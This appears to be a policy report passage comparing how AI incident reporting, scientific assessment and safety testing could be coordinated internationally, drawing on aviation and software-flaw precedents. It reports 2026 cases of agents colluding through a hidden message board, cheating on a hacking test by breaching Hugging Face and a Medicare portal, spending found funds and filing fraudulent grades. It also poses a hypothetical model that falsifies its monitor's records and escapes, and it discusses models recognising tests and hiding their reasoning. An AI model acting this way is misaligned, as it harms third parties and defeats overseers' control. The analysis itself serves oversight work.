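In September, WHO member states were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and whether to leave influenza out (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). France's global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks in November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The latest target for finalizing the annex is May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

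Neither the African nor the European model would replace the existing databases with a single one. A shared ledger can consist of several databases if they follow the same rules and users can search them together. This is probably safer than relying on one database, whose operator could cut off access. In March 2023, GISAID temporarily suspended the access of scientists who had published an analysis of Chinese data from the Wuhan market where many early COVID-19 patients had worked or shopped.

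### Two scientific assessments of AI

AI has two international scientific assessments, which overlap a good deal. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the first after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. The UN's scientific panel produces the second, under rules in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

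| | International AI Safety Report | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
| Authors | More than 30 writers under one chair | 40 members, no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation |
| Role of governments | 29 states, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The General Assembly appoints the members for three years from the Secretary-General's list |
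| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
| Output so far | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with short updates in between | Preliminary report in July 2026 and a brief on loss of control in September |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the UN panel both mainly review existing research, and neither recommends policies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) deliberately narrowed the report's scope to complement the panel. This divides the work to some extent, but far from cleanly, since the panel also covers loss of control.

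Both assessments leave the text to scientists. Governments have much more say over the reports of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, and its biodiversity counterpart, because they help choose the questions and approve the summaries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that a climate assessment takes six to seven years as a result. That would be far too slow for AI. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That figure is already badly out of date.

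The UN panel has shown that it can work faster. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 21 September, the panel had published a brief on the breach. In its summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the panel found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had combined in a real system. Because they are produced quickly, such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

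### Can governments pick the assessment they like?

A second assessment is useful if it catches what the first one missed. Suppose two panels each have a one in five chance of overlooking a new danger. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it only one time in 25. But if half of each panel's misses happen because nobody has published the relevant research, both will overlook it about one time in nine, and adding a third or fourth panel would barely help.

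The two scientific assessments agree on the main point. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same dilemma. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two assessments draw on the same literature and Bengio, who chairs one, also co-chairs the other. But it also means that a government looking for a reassuring report won't find one in either.

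The United States, whose choice matters most, has embraced neither assessment. It backed the first International AI Safety Report but not the second. In February 2026 it forced a recorded vote on the UN panel's members and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. Its delegate called the panel a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Inquirer also quoted the United States as refusing to "cede authority over AI to international bodies". Merging the two assessments would hardly have changed the US position, and it would have given the United States one assessment to oppose instead of two.

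Governments can more easily choose between the two reports by subject. China urged the UN panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less AI expertise, as a "core issue". A government that would rather discuss access than loss of control can quote the UN panel on access and ignore loss of control. The International AI Safety Report now leaves out most subjects like access and capacity-building. A single panel with a broad remit would have the same weakness, because ministers can also quote selectively from one report.

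Incompatible definitions would do more harm. Two assessments that define "AI" or "loss of control" differently can seem to disagree when they don't, and a government can exploit the confusion. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI departs from those of the OECD and the EU by obscuring the role of the people who build the systems. Shared definitions would prevent such confusion. It would also help if the two teams published a joint list of where they differ and why. Britain has already asked the panel's members to agree on a procedure for handling differences among themselves and to publish it.

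There is also a case for keeping two assessments, since either could lapse. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in the session that begins in September 2027, and the International AI Safety Report depends heavily on British support. On balance, the risk that governments will pick and choose between the two seems worth accepting, because a second assessment costs little and a disagreement between reports doesn't force anyone to halt production.

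Neither assessment has a right to inspect what developers keep private. Only developers can hand over unreleased models and agent traces, the step-by-step records of an agent's actions, just as only Indonesia could hand over its virus samples. At the Security Council in September, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, suggested making it mandatory to share full traces, as Xinhua reported in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If the influenza dispute is any guide, developers will want something in return, perhaps confidentiality or protection from lawsuits.

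## Can incident reporting work through many separate systems?

Aviation learns from failure by investigating accidents and collecting confidential reports of near misses. National bodies do most of this work, and no world agency investigates crashes. In the United States, for example, airline pilots have had some protection from penalties since the 1970s in return for reporting their own mistakes.

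### How aviation learns from accidents

The Chicago Convention of 1944 is the founding treaty of international civil aviation. Its Annex 13 settles in advance who does what after a crash:

1. The state where the accident happened investigates, unless it hands the job to another state. It notifies the states that registered the aircraft and those of the airline, designer and manufacturer. For larger aircraft it also notifies the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency.
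2. Each of those states may send a representative, with advisers from the airline or manufacturer, to examine the wreckage and take part in the investigation. A state whose citizens died may send an expert with narrower rights.
3. The investigating state sends out a preliminary report within 30 days.
4. The participating states comment on the draft of the final report. The investigating state either changes the text or, if they wish, attaches their comments.
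5. The investigating state publishes the final report, within 12 months if possible. If it needs longer, it publishes a progress statement on each anniversary.

The sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and courts and regulators deal with blame separately. A state that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to say what it will do in response.

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. Indonesia investigated, and the United States took part because the aircraft was designed and built there. Within ten days the US regulator had warned operators that a faulty sensor could make the aircraft push its own nose down. By December it had estimated that about 15 more crashes could follow over the life of the fleet if the fault wasn't fixed. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software,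 and in March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The regulator had already learned of the danger through existing reporting, so a world investigation agency could have added little to what it knew.

The Ethiopian investigation also shows why it helps to involve several states. American and French investigators thought Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew's actions, and they published their own comments. If Ethiopia had investigated alone, readers would have had only the account of the government that owned the airline.

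Some states publish their reports late or never, which weakens the system. The airlines' association IATA found that states had published final reports for only 57 per cent of accidents between 2018 and 2023. Annex 13 gives ICAO no power to finish an investigation that a state has neglected.

### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

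The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Analysts read each report and may phone the reporter for details. They then remove the names, return the slip that identifies the reporter, and alert whoever can fix the hazard. Many of the anonymous accounts go into a public database.

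The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who filed it. It also waives the fine or licence suspension for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in all. A handful of good reports may be enough to reveal a confusing chart or a badly placed switch, but even the full collection cannot show how often a given error happens, because nobody knows how many people did not report it.

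Britain and several other countries run similar schemes. Their findings can be combined because ICAO maintains a common set of codes for describing occurrences. For example, the code RE means that an aircraft left the runway, whatever language the investigator speaks. EU states must record occurrences in a compatible format and send them to a central European repository.

### One numbering scheme for software flaws

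Computer security has a purer example of a shared definition. In the 1990s, security tools gave the same software flaw different names, so someone who received two warnings could not tell whether they concerned one flaw or two. In 1999 the US non-profit MITRE began a list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly known flaw one number. Heartbleed, a serious flaw researchers found in 2014, is CVE-2014-0160.

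A CVE entry contains little more than a number, a short description and some references, and it does not oblige anyone to fix the flaw. More than 400 organisations, many of them software companies, assign the numbers under common rules, and they issued about 40,000 in 2024. The numbers are useful because others can attach information to them. For example, a supplier can announce that an update fixes a particular CVE, and a hospital can search its computers for that flaw.

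The programme depended on a single funder. On 15 April 2025, MITRE told the programme's board that its contract with the US government would run out the next day. The US cybersecurity agency extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment. By then, some board members had announced a CVE Foundation, which they hoped would take over the list. A computer security centre in Luxembourg launched a decentralised numbering system called GCVE, and in May the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database.

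The founders of these alternatives avoided a return to the confusion of the 1990s by keeping the old numbers usable. GCVE reserved a prefix that automatically converts every CVE number, and the European database lists CVE numbers beside its own. The extension ended in March 2026 without an interruption, and CVE remains the common reference, with the US still providing most of its funding. A shared definition can evidently survive some competition if competitors translate their own terms into it. It would be more fragile if a funder could withdraw at a day's notice and nobody else had a copy.

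The CVE list covers only part of what can go wrong with AI. OpenAI's policy for assigning CVE numbers excludes unsafe model behaviour, such as responses to prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. If an agent used a software flaw to escape a test environment, a CVE number could cover the flaw but not the agent's decision to use it.

### Who has to report an AI incident?

Several laws now require developers to report serious AI incidents. They differ in whom the developer must tell and how soon.

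| Rules | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model provider to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the EU's voluntary code of practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches |
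| California, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Injury or death from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of deception by a model |
| New York, from January 2027 | Frontier developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority in the same emergencies | Almost the same as California |
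| OECD framework | Voluntary | None | An "incident" that leads to harm, or a "hazard" that plausibly could |

The two American laws set different deadlines but require similar reports. Both require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model, according to the statutory texts from CounselStack and the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026). A developer could therefore send nearly the same report to both states. New York's office may also accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule, if one is ever adopted, but it would still receive copies.

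The threshold for reporting is high. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

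### One incident, followed through the rules

Suppose that in March 2027 a model is working on software inside a large Californian company. The company also operates the model in New York and sells other models in Europe. The model falsifies the records that its monitor reads, gets onto the internet and enters the booking system of a hospital in Lisbon, where it uses the hospital's computing power to finish its task. Nobody is hurt. Five weeks later an engineer reads the logs and understands what happened.

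All the deadlines run from about that day, so the five weeks do not count toward them. If the company's lawyers decide that the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, the company must report it to New York within three days and to California within 15. If they decide that the use of a hospital's computers shows no such risk, the company might not report to either state. The EU's code of practice calls for a report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, but it is doubtful whether the AI Act covers a model that the company has never put on the European market. The OECD would class the event at least as a hazard, but nobody has to report it to the OECD. None of these rules clearly obliges the company to tell the hospital.

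Now suppose the booking system fails and a patient is seriously harmed because an operation is delayed. Loss of control has caused an injury, so both American states require a report. The EU may require one too, within two days if the failure seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. The three authorities could receive separate accounts of the same event, written on different days from different amounts of evidence, with no shared reference number to connect them.

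Filing three reports on the same incident is a small burden for a company that can train a frontier model, but the duplicates make incidents hard to count. From January 2028, New York's office must publish an annual report containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, and California's law has a similar provision. If each office reports one anonymous loss-of-control injury, a reader cannot tell whether there was one incident or two. Using the same identifying number for an incident in both reports would solve this without naming the company.

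More bodies will begin collecting incident reports. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that an Illinois law starts in 2027. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that New York's office made that hire only in September 2026. The office may therefore struggle at first to analyse the reports it receives.

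### The incidents of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face began as a problem inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared software store on 12 May. This grew into an unauthorised message board. An internal team saw some of this activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. They rebuilt the store, and within days the agents found a new way to communicate.

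OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill, and between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The next day OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, and on 21 July it told both Hugging Face and the public. Hugging Face, as the victim, and OpenAI, as the developer, each reported only part of the event, so a complete account required both reports.

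On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber agency, published a notice about the risks that the Hugging Face attack had exposed. The government did not yet know that another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website five weeks earlier.

That agent had been researching medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, it got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

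| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had documented it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent its message to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company says it wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account. It accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

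Even New York's 72-hour rule is unlikely to have helped. The breach probably fell below the threshold, because nobody was injured and breaking into someone else's server is not the same as deceiving the developer. If it had qualified, a report would have been due on about 15 August to an office in New York, which may pass reports to other governmental bodies but need not. California's law allows its authorities to share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not list foreign governments, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

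By mid-October, OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents on a dedicated page. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most happened in May or June and that the company discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In another, on 6 October, a model assigned to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports. Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during tests, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

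OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these cases, since probably few of them met a legal threshold. But it did so under its own voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it can change. OpenAI released the framework in September after some bad publicity. Earlier that month, Nolan (2026) had reported that OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters revealed it.

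### One database, or one definition and many collectors?

The simplest remedy would be one global database to which every developer reports. Companies would file each report once, and every government could find it there. Frontier developers are also few compared with airlines, so the database would be cheap to run.

It would have helped Australia less than one might expect, because 54 of the 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office learning of it passed before OpenAI had documented the breach. A pilot usually knows about a near miss at once, but an AI developer may have to search through enormous numbers of logs to find one. Deadlines that start at discovery even slightly favor a company that doesn't look. A duty to monitor agents while they run would remedy this. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached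 Hugging Face, had it covered the July tests.

OpenAI could have prevented the next 29 days of delay, and a short deadline for warning victims would have eliminated most of them. The Australian government accounted for the last nine days and could have saved several of them with an urgent contact point like those governments already maintain for nuclear accidents.

A global database also has drawbacks. It would hold details of unfixed weaknesses, which would make it an attractive target for spies. Developers might write less candid reports if rival governments could read them. The United States seems unlikely to make its companies contribute, since it would not support even an advisory UN panel. If the database had a single funder, it could also face a funding crisis like the CVE list's.

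Separate collectors have a serious weakness because each sees only some of the reports. Suppose a flaw in a widely used testing tool lets agents escape, and regulators have agreed to raise an alarm after five incidents. If three regulators receive two reports each, none raises the alarm, although there are six reports in total. Pooling the reports fixes this only if someone can recognise duplicates, because the six reports might describe two incidents that developers reported to all three regulators. Collectors therefore need a shared definition of an incident, a shared number for each incident and, as with virus sequences, a way to search each other's databases.

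The calls for reform are mostly compatible with separate reporting systems. Xinhua reported that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism at the Security Council in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. The Paris signatories saw value in aligning how they classify incidents. None of these measures requires a single organisation to collect every report.

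The common definition would have to include near misses. Under a definition limited to deaths and injuries, regulators would have learned nothing from the United crew that missed the mountain. The OECD's "hazard" category already includes near misses and would cover most of what OpenAI published in 2026.

Confidentiality will be harder to arrange than in aviation. One anonymous report among 100,000 reveals little about the pilot who wrote it, but with only a few frontier developers, a detailed account of an escaped agent may be enough to identify the company. The new laws help by keeping the reports out of public records, but they contain no promise like the FAA's not to use a report against its author. New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue developers for breaking the same law. That is reasonable for an injury that the developer has to report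 anyway. But developers can often keep near misses to themselves, and they would probably report more of them to a separate body without enforcement powers, as pilots did with NASA.

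## Do safety tests need one standard-setter?

Governments learn from incident reports what has already gone wrong, while safety tests are supposed to find faults earlier. For every safety test, somebody has to choose what to measure, set the pass mark, run the test and decide whether to accept the result, but different people can do each of these. Britain checks a learner driver's eyesight with a number plate 20 metres away and many other countries use an optician's chart, yet most of these countries let foreign visitors drive on a licence from home.

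Governments can accept each other's eyesight tests for drivers because one bad foreign driver does limited harm. If a government accepts another's test of an airliner or an AI model, a mistake in that test could do much more harm.

### How aviation divides the four steps

ICAO sets minimum standards for aircraft, crews and airlines in the annexes to the Chicago Convention, but it does not test aircraft. The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft certifies the design, and the country that registers each aircraft certifies it as fit to fly. Both may demand more than the minimum. A country that cannot meet a standard must tell ICAO how its rules differ.

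Article 33 of the Convention obliges states to accept each other's airworthiness certificates if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's. For new designs, the main regulators have also agreed to accept each other's tests. Under the agreement between the United States and the EU, in force since 2011, the second authority to review a design concentrates on novel features and on points where its own rules differ. This avoids much duplicated work, since certifying an airliner takes years.

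A certificate is worth little if the state behind it has no competent inspectors. In 1999 ICAO therefore began compulsory audits of its member states. The auditors work through a standard list of questions about a state's laws, staff, licensing and inspections, and calculate a score:

Effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

In the early 2020s the world average was a little under 70 per cent, but the target was for every state to reach 75 per cent by 2022. Many states that did not fully meet the conditions for recognition were therefore issuing certificates that other states had a duty to recognise.

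ICAO can publish a bad score, but it cannot stop any aircraft from flying. The United States and the EU can do so, at least over their own territory, and both run their own checks.

| Check | Began | What it examines | Result of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO audit | 1999 | A state's whole system of safety oversight | A published score, and a red flag if the danger is serious |
| US assessment | 1992 | Oversight in states whose airlines serve the US or want to | The state's airlines cannot add US services |
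| EU Air Safety List | 2006 | Single airlines, or all the airlines a state oversees | A ban from EU airspace |

The three checks can disagree. ICAO gave Thailand a red flag in June 2015 because of weaknesses in how it licensed airlines. That December, the United States downgraded Thailand's rating, while the EU reviewed Thailand and banned none of its airlines. ICAO removed the flag in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025. All three used ICAO's standards, so a shared standard does not guarantee a shared verdict. The disagreement did little harm because the United States and the EU each decided only who could fly to their own airports, and a Thai airline could not use EU approval to fly to the United States.

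### The Boeing 737 MAX

Mutual recognition failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and the European regulator, EASA, accepted the design the same month. Two of the planes then crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019.

The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further than originally designed. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and some FAA staff did not know how powerful the software had become. In October 2019, a review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete function in the certification documents.

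Foreign regulators mostly relied on the FAA's work, as their agreements encouraged them to. Brazil's regulator did its own study of pilot training and listed MCAS among the changes pilots had to learn about. Most pilots elsewhere first heard of the software after the Indonesian crash. By March 2019, about 60 airlines had nearly 400 of the aircraft, all with the same fault.

The Ethiopian crash happened on the morning of Sunday 10 March. The regulators then acted in roughly the opposite order to their knowledge of the aircraft:

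| Date in March 2019 | What regulators did |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft. The FAA told foreign regulators that it still considered the design airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom stopped flights, followed by EASA for the whole EU. The FAA said it had no basis for a grounding |
| 13 March | Canada grounded the aircraft, citing satellite data that suggested a similarity between the two crashes. The United States followed a few hours later |

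These three days are only limited evidence for having several regulators. No regulator had grounded the aircraft after the first crash, so their independence did not save anyone on the Ethiopian flight. China also acted before there was much evidence, and could have turned out to be wrong. But flying a dangerous aircraft can kill people, which is worse than losing money by grounding a safe one for a few weeks, so it is useful for several authorities to have the power to ground an aircraft. If the FAA had decided for the whole world, the aircraft would have flown for at least two more days, and probably longer, since the other groundings put the FAA under heavy pressure.

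The separate reviews before the aircraft returned to service probably mattered more. EASA told the FAA in April 2019 that it would approve the design changes itself and review the flight controls more widely, and it also flew its own tests. The FAA cleared the aircraft on 18 November 2020, after Boeing had made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how often it could act. Canada and EASA followed in January 2021, with extra conditions. Both let pilots silence a false, distracting stall alarm, which the FAA had not done. EASA also got Boeing to commit to developing another source of data to back up the two sensors.

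China approved the changes only in December 2021, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023. Some observers suspected that the trade dispute with the United States contributed to the delay. Countries can use a right to refuse another regulator's certificate for purposes other than safety, and there is no good way in aviation to distinguish those refusals from ones based on safety.

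The regulators spread the error in 2017 by accepting one authority's result without looking closely at the part that was wrong, but they were able to limit it in 2019 because they could withdraw that acceptance without anyone's permission. A world certification agency would have been open to the same mistake, because it would have depended on the same documents from Boeing, and nobody could have grounded the aircraft over its objections.

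### One AI model with three scores

No country issues frontier models anything like the certificates aircraft receive, and the Paris signatories left safety standards to national authorities. The closest thing to shared testing is a series of joint exercises by the Network of government institutes.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these results:

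| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, per cent correct | 89.9, later 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of the model's answer that is right, with recall (R), the share of the right answer that the model gives. It equals 2PR/(P + R), so a model must do well on both to score well.

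The mathematics gap was an accident, because the institutes' programs differed in how they picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how much they let the model write. After the three teams compared their code and logs, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points, although the model had not changed.

The reading gap came from deliberate choices about how to instruct the model, not from mistakes. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions, and Singapore added four worked examples. The American figure is closer to what the model can do for a skilled user, while the British figure is closer to what a casual user would get.

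Suppose the reading test measured a dangerous ability, and regulators had agreed to require extra safeguards at a score of 80 or more. The United States would have required them, while Britain and Singapore would have allowed the model without them, even though all three used the same measure and threshold.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest exercise so far. Its results are more reassuring about set-ups but less so about grading. Nine members, not including the United States, tested AI agents instead of chatbots, and Britain led the part on hacking. Teams gave two models 119 computer security puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and varied one setting at a time. Most of the changes made little difference. New instructions had no significant effect, and neither did removing one of the agent's tools, because the agents usually found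 another way to do the task. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Only temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had a clear effect, and only on one of the two models. The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of these settings.

Broken tests were a bigger problem. Faults in the test environment appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Such faults make a model look less capable than it is, so a test for dangerous abilities makes it look too safe.

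The other part, which Singapore led, tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. People and AI models both graded the agents' behaviour, and the two disagreed on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the language and the grading model. For example, when an agent began a criminal task and then paused to ask a question, the human graders failed it for partly complying, while some AI graders passed it because it had not finished the crime. The AI graders were usually more lenient, although in Mandarin they were stricter.

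One central laboratory would probably have missed some of what the national teams found. The Canadian team noticed that agents completed fewer harmful tasks in Farsi than in English, but mainly because they struggled to use the translated tools. A reader who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that the agents were more cautious in Farsi. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

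The Network has since agreed on part of the answer. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), its first guidance document, recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but lets them vary instructions and settings to suit the purpose of the test. That seems right, since instructions that suit one model may hide what another can do. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it defers guidance on agents, attacks on safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave. The members therefore share part of a method for measuring models, but they have not agreed on a pass mark. They plan to turn to agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of their July meeting in Seoul by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

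### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

A developer that can choose its evaluator may choose an easy one. This has happened with medical devices in Europe, where any of several dozen approved certifiers can clear a device for sale across the EU. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the same design flaws as a recalled one, and found a certifier in Slovakia that was willing to approve it.

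An AI developer could get a favorable result from an honest evaluator by picking one that uses basic instructions, grades with a lenient model or stops after one attempt. On one of the two sets of hacking puzzles, each model solved about half of the puzzles in some attempts but not in others, so the number of attempts alone could decide whether a test detected an ability. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but there are doubts about how independent the field is. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the related problem that access to a company does not by itself produce useful results.

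Even with one standard-setter, there could be more than one evaluator. Suppose each evaluator has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and evaluators make their mistakes independently. With one evaluator, the model gets through 30 per cent of the time. With three, it gets through 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³) if it must pass all three tests, but about 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³) if one pass is enough and the developer can try all three. Whether adding evaluators greatly reduces or greatly increases the risk therefore depends on the rule for accepting results.

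Under the strict rule, if each evaluator also fails a safe model 10 per cent of the time, three of them together will block about 27 per cent of safe models. Regulators would need some way to investigate disagreements before blocking a model. The 2.7 per cent figure is also too optimistic, because evaluators often share benchmarks, and a flaw in a shared benchmark, such as a puzzle with the wrong file name, would mislead all of them.

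Regulators could prevent most shopping for favorable test results without making one body the sole evaluator, by requiring developers to register each test before it starts and disclose every result. A developer could not then report one pass and hide two failures. After their 2024 exercise, the institutes discussed registering tests in advance. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members also agree that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They have not settled how much to withhold when a test concerns a dangerous ability.

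Relying on one evaluator could also leave no one to run safety tests if that evaluator has to stop. In August 2026, AISI reported that its own agents had acted against real people during a hacking test. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests and could not resume most of its testing until around the end of September (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). If AISI had been the world's only qualified tester, governments would have had to choose between delaying new models and releasing them without those tests. The United States finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing hacking ability that August, according to Stanciuc (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026).

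A country can protect itself from unsafe aircraft more easily than from unsafe AI. An airliner needs the consent of each country it flies to, so a lenient regulator mostly endangers people who fly in its own territory. A country can ban the sale of an AI model, but the ban does not protect it from a model that escapes from a developer elsewhere. The agents that broke into the Medicare portal did not need Australia's approval. Everyone's protection against loss of control therefore depends on the least demanding country with a frontier developer. This makes a common minimum standard, and checks that each government applies it, more important for AI than for aircraft. For this reason, some proposals would have an international body certify whole jurisdictions.

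### Tests that a model can recognise

A common minimum usually means a common test, and companies can design products to pass a test they know in advance. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to recognise the official laboratory test and reduce their emissions during it, and the cars passed for years. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove some of them on ordinary roads with measuring equipment and found that one emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test, even in an independent laboratory, would not have revealed this.

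AI models may do something similar without anyone programming them to. In the Network's exercise on agents, some agents wrote that they were in a simulation, and one went on to produce a false identity while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly. These few remarks show that a model can notice a test, but not that the agents would have behaved better in reality.

UK AISI reported on 2 December 2026 that this kind of problem is getting worse. Its *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May the institute had warned that monitorability might decline, and it has since tracked monitorability in its tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitorability depends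 on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Part of the problem is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over very long texts.

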